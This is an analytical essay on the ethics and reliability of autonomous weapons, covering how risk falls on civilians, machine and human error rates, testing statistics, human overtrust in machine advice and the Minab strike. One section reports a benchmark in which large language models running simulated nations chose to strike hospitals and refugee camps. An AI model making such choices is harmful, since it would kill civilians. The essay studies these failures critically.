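Simpson and Müller's first condition rules out saving soldiers by using a machine that kills more civilians, a trade many governments would find tempting. If a machine would save 50 of B's soldiers in an operation but kill five more of A's civilians than infantry would, B may not use it, because r2 is higher than r1. Some writers on military ethics disagree.

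In 2005 the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin proposed a ranking of a state's duties when it fights terrorism. They placed the lives of the state's own soldiers above the lives of foreign civilians in territory it does not effectively control. They argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, and in Israel often a conscript, so the state needs a compelling reason to endanger him for people to whom it has no special duty. In their view, terrorists who fight from among civilians are responsible for the danger to those civilians.

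Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that an army should take as much care around the other side's civilians as around its own. In their example, Hezbollah fighters have seized a kibbutz in northern Israel and are sheltering among civilians, who are Israelis in one version and villagers from southern Lebanon in another. Margalit and Walzer thought the army should accept the same risk to its soldiers in both. McMahan, who gave the "priority of combatants" thesis its name, also rejects it. Simpson and Müller side with the critics, even though Kasher and Yadlin's view would have made their own conclusion easier to reach. On that view, machines could be permissible in some cases where r2 exceeded r1.

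Kasher and Yadlin are right that a state has special duties to its citizens, including those in uniform, but special duties usually affect whom one may help first much more than whom one may endanger. A mother may pull her own child from a river before a stranger's child, but she may not push the stranger's child in to keep her own afloat. When an army spares its soldiers by using a tactic more dangerous to civilians, its own weapons kill the additional civilians, so it is choosing whom to endanger rather than whom to rescue. The argument that conscripts may not have chosen to be there is also weaker than it looks, because the civilians didn't choose to be there either and aren't threatening anyone.

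The critics' position has limits. If B's soldiers are fighting to stop a massacre in country A, the civilians they endanger may be the people they came to save. Those civilians gain from the operation, so it seems fair for them to bear some of the risk. And if soldiers who fight for a just cause keep their right to life, as McMahan believes, their deaths are wrongful too, and an army cannot disregard them. Neither point supports a general permission to shift risk onto bystanders who gain nothing.

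The dispute also bears on the claim that policy H is unavailable. B could give up some of its soldiers' added safety by keeping observers close enough to see whether a man is carrying a rifle, or by waiting until a patrol has checked a building before sending in a machine. Suppose the 10 million people with no risk under policy G accepted a risk of 1 in 5 million, and this cut the risk to the others from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 2 million. Expected deaths would fall from ten to seven, the risk would be more equal, and everyone would still be safer than with no intervention. If such an option exists, B cannot defend G as the best it can do for A's civilians. The second condition should therefore cover what is feasible when soldiers accept some danger, much as Walzer required of soldiers clearing cellars. Simpson and Müller's wording refers to technology, so an army could satisfy it with excellent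 sensors and no soldiers nearby.

### An average that hides losers

The term r2 seems to stand for a single risk shared by all of A's civilians, and Simpson and Müller mostly write about them as one group. Real sensors are unlikely to endanger everyone equally. In an invented example, human forces would expose each of a district's 100,000 civilians to a 1 in 1,000 risk of wrongful death. Autonomous weapons would be much safer for most of them, but 1,000 civilians look like fighters to the sensors, perhaps because they carry long tools to work.

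| Group | Deaths under human forces | Risk under machines | Deaths under machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99,000 other civilians | 99 | 1 in 5,000 | about 20 |
| 1,000 who resemble fighters | 1 | 1 in 50 | 20 |
| All 100,000 | 100 | about 1 in 2,500 on average | about 40 |

The average risk drops by 60 per cent, so on one reading the first condition is easily met. But the 1,000 people with tools face 20 times their previous risk, and they suffer half the deaths despite being one per cent of the population. Policy G made nobody worse off than with no intervention, whereas this case is a harsher version of policy F, which multiplied the losers' risk by only five.

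Simpson and Müller's own premises therefore count against the weapon. The Precaution Thesis requires a justification to each person, and a farmer with a hoe can object that the machines have made him less safe, even if they have made his neighbours safer. The first condition is consistent with the thesis only if it compares r2 with r1 for each civilian, or at least for each group whose risk a competent tester could distinguish.

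Forbidding every increase in anyone's risk, however, would be too strict. A household in a remote area that infantry never visited will be slightly less safe once drones can reach it, and a rule that prohibited the weapon on that household's account would bring back the problem of paralysis. Contractualists can avoid this by comparing the strength of each person's complaint. The farmer's risk rises by 1.9 percentage points, while each of the 99,000 others would miss out on a reduction of only 0.08 points if B kept to human forces, so his complaint is nearly 24 times as strong as any of theirs. A household whose risk rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 990 would have a weaker complaint than theirs, because the increase is only about 0.001 points.

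An ex post contractualist may reach the opposite verdict. Somebody dies wrongfully under either policy, and every victim's complaint is about being killed, so the strongest complaints on each side are equal. Scanlon originally allowed the number of people affected to break such a tie, which would favour 40 deaths over 100. The ex post view is usually the more restrictive of the two about risk, but it is more permissive in this case.

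Frick's view has trouble with large numbers too. He imagines that one miner, Jones, is trapped underground and will die unless others spend money to rescue him. The same money could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from three per cent to one per cent. Frick would save Jones, though the safety work would save two lives on average. But if there were 1,000 other miners, so that the safety work would save 20 lives on average, he thinks the money should go on safety. He admits that his contractualism cannot explain this without a further principle about the total loss of life. Rüger objects that a theory has little value of its own if other principles can be added whenever it gives the wrong answer. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds the same tension in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most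 at risk, and thinks it may be impossible to reconcile ex ante contractualism with all our intuitions.

Sixty lives are too many to dismiss, and someone who follows Frick that far might let them outweigh the farmers' complaint. But the mine is a misleading comparison in one respect. Nobody put Jones underground to threaten the other miners, whereas the same army causes all the deaths in the district under either policy. When B tells the farmers that its machines save 60 of their neighbours, it means that it would otherwise kill those 60 itself. The farmers can reply that B could avoid killing those people in other ways.

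### When nobody knows who the losers are

Suppose instead that B has noticed no pattern in the errors. As far as anyone can tell, every civilian's risk falls to about 1 in 2,500. On Frick's view, the weapon now resembles the second vaccine, since everyone would choose it in ignorance. If a tester then discovers the problem with long tools, the weapon resembles the third vaccine, with its 1,000 doomed children, even though the farmers' actual risk has been 1 in 50 all along.

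Rüger's example of the lost file suggests that such a discovery should not matter so much. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer offers another way to avoid the problem, which is to discount complaints by the objective risk rather than by people's estimates of it. If "objective" covers stable facts about how a sensor reacts to a hoe, the farmers have a strong complaint before anyone runs the test. But if the world is described in enough detail, the objective risk to any particular farmer may be close to zero or one, since it may already be settled which of them will cross the weapon's path.

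Frick's more practical answer is that it is permissible to use a vaccine without identifying the children it will fail if the necessary test would be unreasonably expensive. That defence might help a developer who searched seriously and still missed an obscure flaw, but not one who never looked. Photographing people with hoes, ladders and umbrellas and running the pictures through a classifier costs very little compared with developing the weapon. An army's ignorance of a flaw should not make policy F an acceptable risk if the army could have found the flaw cheaply.

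Once B knows about the problem, it could warn people not to carry long tools outdoors. Warnings sometimes shift responsibility. In another of Scanlon's examples, a city has to remove hazardous waste and tells residents to stay indoors, and someone who climbs the fence out of curiosity has little to complain about. But the city acts to protect the residents, and staying in for a day is a small burden. Farmers who could not take their tools to the fields would lose their living, and they would be giving it up to make an enemy's weapon more reliable.

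B can do better by changing how it uses the weapon. *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp, 2015) argues that regulation can require standards that protect people who would otherwise lose from a risky activity, and can redirect some of the activity's benefits to them. The weapon could hold its fire whenever it detects a person with a long object and leave the decision to soldiers. If the soldiers exposed the 1,000 to the old risk of 1 in 1,000, about one of them would die instead of 20, and total deaths would fall from about 40 to about 21. Nobody would be worse off than under human forces and 99,000 people would be safer, as under policy G. An army that can do this cannot defend the original plan on the grounds that it would kill about 40 people instead of 100.

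Soldiers may be too far away to take over, or the sensors may confuse people in a way that no simple rule picks out. B then has to choose between a policy that kills more people and one that sacrifices a minority for the rest, unless it keeps the weapon out of districts where that minority lives. That could mean leaving real enemies alone, and perhaps losing ground to them. Biggar thinks that fully autonomous weapons may be worth their risks when the threat is grave enough, but that an army must refuse some risks even if that means defeat.

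## Whether making fewer errors than people is enough

Simpson and Müller's first condition, that r2 must be lower than r1, is useful only if some weapon can meet it, and roboticists have argued for more than a decade about whether any will. Meeting it may also prove little, because a weapon that errs less than an average soldier may still err more than a well-trained one, or more than an average soldier aided by the weapon's sensors.

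### Arkin's hope

The best-known humanitarian case for autonomous weapons comes from an American roboticist, Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers keep breaking the laws of war, despite legislation and training, because combat puts them under more strain than people can bear.
2. Robots could eventually keep those laws better than soldiers do, at least in narrow kinds of mission.
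3. If they did, fewer civilians would die.
4. So there may be a moral duty to use them.

Arkin does not require perfection. In an earlier article, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he wrote that better-than-human performance could reduce civilian deaths "even if still imperfect". He compares the duty in the fourth step to the duty Human Rights Watch has urged on armies to use precision-guided bombs when fighting in cities.

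He gives six reasons for the second premise. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when identification is uncertain. It can carry better sensors than human eyes. It feels no fear or anger. It can avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Finally, it could record crimes committed by the soldiers beside it.

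Arkin is more cautious than his reputation suggests. He describes his prototype, which ran only in simulation, as baby steps, and he supports a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they meet international standards. He later recommended limiting them to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter in the Korean demilitarised zone, and to intense wars between states.

The evidence for Arkin's first premise mostly concerns crimes. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, published in 2006, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. A robot without anger would presumably not do that. But anger does not seem to have caused the strike in Kabul, where the attackers mistook an aid worker for a fighter. An army that replaced its soldiers with machines could therefore commit fewer crimes but make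 more mistakes, and Arkin's argument works only if the combined total falls.

### Sharkey's doubts

Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, argued that we cannot count on machines ever distinguishing civilians from combatants as well as soldiers can. He gave three reasons. Machines' sensors could detect a human being but not much more, and British teenagers were already defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. Programmers had no definition of a civilian to encode, because the law defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Even with perfect sensors, machines would lack the common sense needed to understand a scene.

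Sharkey also objected that Arkin's prototype did not address the problem. The prototype, an "ethical governor", was a program that checked a proposed attack against rules, but it relied on other systems, not yet built, to identify what was in front of the weapon. If those systems mistook an old woman in a wheelchair for a tank, a governor that worked correctly would still apply the laws of war as if she were one.

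Machine learning has since weakened Sharkey's second point, because engineers can train a classifier on labelled pictures instead of writing down a definition of a civilian. But somebody still has to label the pictures, and liability often depends on facts that no picture shows. A man digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or mending a drain. Sharkey's doubt about common sense has held up better than his doubt about sensors. He conceded in a footnote that an unforeseen breakthrough could prove him wrong.

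In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman accept that soldiers often misjudge, but deny that this justifies automating the decision to kill. They would rather study the conditions in which soldiers' reasoning fails, and improve training, monitoring and accountability. If that reduced soldiers' errors, a machine would have to meet a higher standard to outperform them.

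### Fewer errors than whom

Arkin's fourth step assumes, without saying so, that an army with several ways to achieve the same aim should choose the one that wrongfully kills the fewest people. This principle covers every available option, so causing fewer wrongful deaths than one of them is not enough. Each row in the invented example below is a way of carrying out the same 1,000 attacks, except the last, in which the army calls them off.

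| Who or what attacks | Wrongful deaths |
|---|---|
| Average soldiers | 40 |
| Autonomous weapons | 20 |
| The best-trained soldiers | 15 |
| Average soldiers assisted by machines | 10 |
| Nobody | 0 |

The autonomous weapon causes half as many deaths as average soldiers would. An army that could choose only between the two would have a strong reason to use the weapon. If any of the other options is available, the principle no longer supports using the weapon.

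An army often has too few of its best-trained soldiers to send them on every patrol. It would be unfair to reject a machine for making more errors than those soldiers if they would not have been sent anyway. The comparison is fair if the army could have trained more soldiers to that standard but bought machines instead because they were cheaper.

Arkin's case for autonomous weapons is weaker when they are compared with assisted soldiers, because most of his six reasons do not require leaving the decision to a machine. A soldier can use better sensors, and software can combine information for him and warn him when it contradicts his expectations. A remotely piloted vehicle can be sacrificed as readily as an autonomous one, and an unarmed robot can record crimes. Only speed and freedom from emotion clearly favour removing the person. Speed is decisive against an incoming missile, but seldom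 in deciding whether to shoot a man standing on a roof.

Assistance may also be impossible. If the enemy jams the radio link to a drone, nobody can review its targets, and the alternative may be to shell the area with artillery, which cannot distinguish combatants from civilians. An autonomous drone that makes more errors than an assisted soldier could still be much better than shelling.

Not attacking is the most demanding standard of comparison, but calling off an attack can also lead to deaths. If the 1,000 attacks would stop combatants from killing 300 civilians, the last row of the table does not count those 300 deaths. Not attacking is still the right comparison for an attack that no commander would have ordered if it meant risking a patrol, because soldiers would then have killed nobody.

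### How often people are wrong

Nobody knows the human error rate well. In *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated air strikes by the American-led coalition against Islamic State in Iraq. The coalition's figures implied that about one strike in 157 had killed a civilian. Khan and Gopal visited the sites of about 100 strikes in three areas and found that one in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the coalition's rate. Some of the gap may come from their choice of areas, but some exists because the coalition rarely visited the sites.

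These figures combine misidentifications with collateral killings. Khan, reporting for *The New York Times* in 2021, examined more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon reports on civilian casualties. The military attributed about four per cent of the cases to misidentification. Khan found that it was a major factor in 17 per cent of the incidents at the sites she visited, and that these incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilians killed or hurt there. Larry Lewis, an analyst who reviewed American operations in Afghanistan for the military, attributed about half the incidents in which American forces harmed civilians to misidentification. Afghanistan involved more fighting on the ground, so both estimates may be right.

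A weapon that wrongfully killed someone in one attack out of 50 would do so a tenth as often as people do by Khan and Gopal's count, but three times as often by the coalition's. An army that undercounts its victims therefore makes the standard for its machines harder to meet. Machines also usually keep better records than soldiers do, so they could look worse merely because their errors are easier to find.

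Excellent training doesn't eliminate mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gunners confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. One case cannot establish an error rate, but these were elite soldiers with air support and working radios. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he still concludes that in close ground combat a person should make the decision, with a machine informing it.

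### How often machines are wrong

The best-documented early failures involve the Patriot, an American air-defence system, during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March the system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and a Patriot battery shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed an American Hornet jet and killed its pilot. The operators could have intervened, but they had little time and had learned to trust the software.

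The Patriots faced only nine enemy missiles in that war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that because friendly aircraft so greatly outnumbered targets, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to kill someone. This is the same base-rate problem as in the town with 100 combatants, with pilots in place of civilians. The Patriot's error rate was tiny relative to the number of aircraft that passed safely, but two of its roughly eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft.

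Later figures concern recognition more than killing. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Defense Department data show that the American targeting system Maven correctly identifies objects about 60 per cent of the time. Bloomberg reported the same figure in 2024, along with 84 per cent for human analysts and less than 30 per cent for Maven in snow. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

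These numbers are poor, but they do not measure the rate of wrongful killing. Overlooking a camouflaged tank does not itself harm civilians. A program that labels every tank and every tractor a tank might still score well on a test with few tractors. Comparing r1 with r2 requires knowing how often false alarms occur, which recognition figures seldom include separately.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), a benchmark, tested for a different kind of failure, in which large language models choose to attack civilians in a simulated air war. In each simulation, a single model ran six fictional nations, which took turns over 14 rounds. Each nation chose three actions per round from a menu of 30, five of which were strikes on plainly civilian places, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models. A simulation contained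 252 actions if every nation used all its turns.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about 67% | 3.47 | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 0.6% |
| Gemini-2.5 | about 17% | 0.90 | 0.4% |

The last column is simple arithmetic, and the same behaviour looks much less alarming there than in the first. There were too few runs to distinguish GPT-4o from Gemini-2.5 statistically.

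Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target, such as a bridge or a power station, a casualty value based on three historical attacks. The models chose more harmful strikes as the crisis went on, with the average value rising from 16.5 in early rounds to 27.7 in late ones. The values are rough and work better for comparing models than for estimating deaths.

The models struck a target that the menu identified as a hospital, so weak sensors were not the cause. The strike would be a violation by any standard. Newer models have replaced all three, and a military version might behave differently. Drinkall also did not put human officers through the same crisis, so the benchmark cannot show that people would have been more restrained.

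### The school in Minab

Children died in the American strike on the school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, while UN and Iranian officials had earlier reported at least 168. The part that AI played is disputed, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the strike may not supply what the benchmarks lack, a real case in which AI helped to choose the target.

The error began with people, who left an outdated database entry listing the school as part of a military compound. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. Former officials told Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame.

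Later reports give the software a larger role. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* says investigators found that Central Command's staff relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to detect outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that finding faults in the intelligence was not its responsibility and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the attack by itself. David Petraeus, a retired American general, has said he believes a person made the final decision.

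These accounts are compatible. Software may have recommended the school, and a person may have approved it, because a database listed it as a military site. If so, Minab was a failure of assisted targeting and does not show how autonomous weapons would perform. It also does not show that people working alone would have done better, since people had overlooked the school for years. But speed probably made the mistake harder to catch. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds.

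The Minab case can also be used to argue for more automation. A playground and sports markings were visible on satellite images, and a program that compared the target list with recent images or public maps might have spotted them. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could prevent a similar error, provided that staff do not rely on the new check and look less carefully themselves.

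### Equal rates and different failures

Even if better data eventually showed that a human unit and an autonomous weapon had the same error rate, they might fail in different ways. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each make one attack a day, and each attack has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of killing someone wrongfully. On average they wrongfully kill one person a day, and the chance that they kill ten or more on any given day is about one in nine million. If 1,000 copies of a program replace them, the program might work perfectly except in a certain condition, perhaps an unusual kind of haze, that arises on one day in 1,000 and causes every copy to kill a civilian. The average is still one death a day, but the deaths come 1,000 at a time, about once every three years.

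Even if machines and soldiers are expected to cause the same number of wrongful deaths, there are reasons to prefer one to the other, though not for someone who counts only expected deaths. A fault shared by many machines could kill a thousand people in a day, which could destroy a whole community and leave commanders no chance to stop the attacks after learning of the first few deaths. Soldiers who discover that they have shot a child usually become more careful, while a program that has misclassified one child will misclassify the next one who looks the same. However, once engineers find a shared fault, an update can remove it from every copy overnight, which is faster than any army can retrain all its soldiers. Machines therefore have the advantage where investigators find errors quickly, and people have it where errors stay hidden for weeks.

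Human errors cluster too, so the contrast is less sharp than it appears in the example. Ramos's snipers and machine-gunners seemed to confirm each other, but they were all looking at the same smoky ridge with the same expectation. In Minab, one wrong entry misled everyone who relied on it.

Opponents can also exploit a consistent fault. If fighters learn that a weapon never attacks people with umbrellas, they will carry umbrellas. The developers will then have to remove the exception, which endangers everyone else who carries one. An enemy might also want the weapon to kill civilians, for the publicity. Sharkey mentions the Harpy, an Israeli drone that seeks out radar signals but cannot tell whether a radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school. Soldiers fall for tricks too, but they warn one another and may not all fall for the same one, while a trick that works on one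 copy of a program works on every copy.

Field conditions also drift away from test conditions. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a short paper against such weapons, explains that developers commonly split one collection of data at random, then train the program on one part and test it on the other. The test pictures therefore come from the same places and seasons as the training pictures. If the enemy changes uniforms or winter comes, the measured accuracy no longer applies. The reported drop in Maven's accuracy in snow suggests how large the effect can be. Soldiers also see worse in snow, but they can tell that conditions have changed.

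### What a faultless test proves

Even a perfect test result supports a fairly modest claim. Suppose testers put a weapon through *n* independent trials and it never makes a wrongful attack. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually ask how high *p* could be before a clean run became less than five per cent likely, which means solving

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

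Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the *rule of three*, testers who see no errors in 3,000 trials can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about one in 1,000, but they cannot claim that it is zero. A force that then used the weapon in 5,000 attacks could wrongfully kill up to five people on average without contradicting the test. If the weapon made one error during testing, testers would need about 4,700 trials to make the same claim.

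The number of trials needed therefore depends on the human error rate that the weapon has to beat. If people err in one attack in five, as Khan and Gopal found, 14 trials without an error would be enough. At the coalition's rate of one in 157, testers would need about 470. If well-trained soldiers working with machines erred only once in 10,000 attacks, testers would need 30,000. In every case, comparing an error-free trial on a range with an air strike on a city makes the weapon look better than it is.

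The trials must also be independent. If the 3,000 consist of 300 scenes filmed from ten angles, a fault that appears in one view of a scene will probably appear in the others. The evidence may then be worth little more than 300 independent trials, which would give a bound of about one in 100. The bound may also be weaker for some groups than for people overall. If only 30 of the trials included a person with a long tool, testers could rule out only error rates above about one in ten for the farmers with hoes.

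More trials would fix these defects, but they would not make the test range resemble the battlefield. The rule of three assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test cases, and an enemy who studies the weapon will try to create conditions the tests did not cover. Sharkey has asked how anyone could fully test a system against adaptive and unpredictable enemies. Perhaps nobody can, but armies cannot fully test soldiers this way either, although they have centuries of experience with how soldiers behave when surprised.

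### Adding a person who approves

Requiring a person to approve each target can remedy the machine's errors only if that person is willing to disagree with it. The Patriot crews trusted a system that was wrong. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. They believed it was diving at them, although their instruments showed it climbing. Arkin cites this as an example of scenario fulfilment.

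Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond when a machine contradicts them. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each image as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion, and could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said it could be wrong, and its advice was random.

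In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy was 72.1 per cent at first and fell to 53.8 per cent in those cases. In the second, conducted online with 423 people, participants reversed 67.3 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot's appearance made little difference. When a plain machine gave the second group its verdict in a text box, they still reversed in 65.1 per cent of cases.

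These results suggest how much less protection human approval might give when reviewers defer to the weapon. Suppose a weapon proposes 100 targets, all civilians. A reviewer who is right 72 per cent of the time would reject 72 if he kept to his own view. If he gives way to the weapon in 58.3 per cent of his disagreements with it, he rejects only about 30, and about 70 people die instead of 28. The true loss might be smaller, because participants gave way less often when they had been right or had first seen civilians.

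Holbrook and colleagues tested memory for flashing symbols and did not try to reproduce military target identification. The participants had no military training, and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been correct. Deferring to the robot wasn't foolish in itself. The second group rated it as more capable than themselves, and deferring would have improved their results if it had been right 90 per cent of the time. Their mistake was to trust it without any evidence of its accuracy. Real analysts might learn a system's record, though in war they often don't find out who was killed.

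Experience with AI may help people avoid relying on it too much. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, but the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Time matters too, because an officer with 20 seconds for each name, as in the accounts of Lavender, can hardly form his own view to compare with the machine's output.

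Human approval can reduce wrongful deaths even when the reviewer is less accurate than the machine. If both must independently identify a target as a combatant before anyone fires, the reviewer prevents some mistaken strikes and adds none, but he also prevents some strikes on real combatants. To get this benefit, an army has to treat the reviewer's doubt as a veto, give him time to examine the target before he sees the machine's answer, and not blame him for combatants who get away.

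### Reliable for whom and for what

All these comparisons treat an error rate as a property of the weapon. Nathan Wood rejects this in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*. His first example is a rifle, which jams more or less often depending on who is holding it and whether they use it in a forest, a swamp or a sandy desert. A marine who cleans the sand from his rifle may get better results in a desert than a novice in a laboratory. So Wood would ask whether a weapon is reliable for a certain task in the hands of a certain user, and he would compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones, rather than machines with people.

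Wood's second example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source in its path and generally cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. If somebody fires it into an area with both, it may destroy the wrong one. Wood denies that this makes the missile unreliable, since it did exactly what an informed user would predict, and he blames the person who fired it there. He thinks it may be acceptable to send an autonomous system to clear an enemy trench if its users confine it to that trench and to a short period. His reason is that an army could permissibly shell the same trench without making any further judgements.

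Wood's account is a good reply to critics who want to condemn all autonomous weapons on the basis of one accuracy figure. It also means that Arkin's supporters cannot defend using a weapon in a city by citing its record at sea. But it puts a heavy burden on users. A general who knows that snow halves a weapon's accuracy must be ready to stop using it when snow falls, perhaps in the middle of a battle. The account also works best for faults that somebody understands, such as the risk that a radar-seeking missile will hit a civilian transmitter, which a user can avoid by not firing it near one. If nobody has discovered that a classifier misidentifies hoes, users cannot guard against that error.

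In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said it would not provide its models for fully autonomous weapons because today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough. He contrasted these systems with the judgement of highly trained professional troops, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, and he did not oppose the partly autonomous ones in use in Ukraine. His objection would therefore no longer apply if the systems became reliable enough, unlike objections that would apply even to a system that made no errors.

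Amodei's standard is the best-trained soldier, which is stricter than Arkin's. Amodei gave no error rate at which the company would change its position. His objection also does not rule out assisted targeting, and Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets. If the people who approve those targets defer as readily as Holbrook's participants did, a model too unreliable to choose targets alone could in effect choose them. Wood would add that calling a model "not reliable enough" is incomplete without specifying the task and the user. A model that cannot pick out fighters in a crowded street might still be reliable enough to guard an empty stretch of sea.

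## Whether a machine may be set to do what a person may not

The obvious way to program an autonomous weapon is to give it the rules that already govern when soldiers may kill. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, call the assumption behind this the *Reduction to Acts Thesis*. It holds that one may program a machine to do something in a situation if and only if an impartial person would be permitted to do it in that situation. If the thesis is true, a weapon may wrongfully kill no more often than a soldier facing the same choices may. If it is false, the permitted rate for the weapon could be higher or lower.

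One argument seems to support the thesis. We ought to program machines to do what they ought to do. What they ought to do depends on the effects of each option, which are the same whether a person or a machine chooses. Francis and Karhu reply that machines aren't moral agents, so "ought" can't mean the same thing for them. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that a toaster ought to toast bread. In that sense, a weapon ought to fire whenever an authorised person tells it to, even at an innocent civilian, but a person given that order ought to refuse.

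The thesis could still be true for some other reason, so Francis and Karhu also look for counterexamples. They start from the fact that a programmer gives a machine a disposition instead of performing an act. A car programmed to brake for pedestrians may never meet one, or may brake for dozens. Judging the program therefore requires considering everything that results from the car having it.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

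A disposition can do good without ever being acted on, if other people know about it. Francis and Karhu imagine a police department that replaces its hostage negotiators with robots programmed to answer any kidnapping with immediate lethal force, which would kill the hostages too. If would-be kidnappers know this, there will probably be no kidnappings. The department may well be permitted to program the robots this way, although nobody facing an actual kidnapping could permissibly order the attack. A more extreme example is a machine that will destroy the world if anyone launches nuclear weapons at its owners. If rival states are certain to act rationally and nothing can go wrong, the machine makes nuclear war impossible.

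An army might try something similar against fighters who launch rockets from beside occupied houses. Suppose the fighters launch 200 times a year, soldiers hold their fire because of the families inside, and the rockets kill 40 people. The army then announces that its drones will destroy every such launcher before it fires, though each strike will kill five civilians. The policy reduces deaths only if the fighters attempt fewer than eight launches a year, so it has to deter more than 96 per cent of them, and fighters who want civilians to die may not be deterred at all.

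Francis and Karhu's examples are persuasive largely because the machines are unlikely ever to act. A force that accepts a rate of wrongful killing expects its weapon to kill civilians, and it must justify those deaths as well as the threat. Fighters also can't respond to a disposition they can't predict. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, an article on human control and responsibility, discusses the unpredictability of self-learning weapons but holds that this need not rule out their use under restricted conditions.

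Public knowledge of what a program does can also be a reason not to use it. Francis and Karhu think it can be wrong to program a machine to do something a person would be permitted to do. For example, a soldier is sometimes permitted to shoot back at a window from which someone has fired at him. If everyone knew that a weapon always shot back, an enemy could fire from a hospital window to make it attack the hospital.

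### Not knowing who will die

The other argument against the thesis concerns what programmers don't know. Talbot and colleagues (2017) suggested that a programmer might ignore a moral constraint if it was very unlikely to matter. Francis and Karhu doubt this, partly because programmers rarely program just one machine. If each car has a 0.01 per cent chance of getting into a certain kind of collision, the chance that at least one of 100,000 cars will is about 99.995 per cent.

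They rely instead on uncertainty about who will benefit and who will die. Three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have blood types A, B and AB and the same rare disease. The disease will soon enter one of three equally likely stages, the same one in all three patients. Each stage is harmless to patients with one of the blood types and kills those with the other two. A drug that must be given to all three or to none would cure the two patients who would otherwise die and kill the one who would otherwise live.

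If a doctor knows the stage, giving the drug means killing a particular patient who would have survived in order to save two others, and most people think that is wrong. If the doctor doesn't know the stage, the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from two-thirds to one-third, and giving it seems permissible. Now suppose someone must program a medical robot before the disease progresses, and nobody can change the program afterwards. The programmer doesn't know the stage either, so programming the robot to give the drug seems permissible too. But the stage will be known when the robot acts. The programmer may therefore set the robot to give the drug in a situation where a doctor may not give it.

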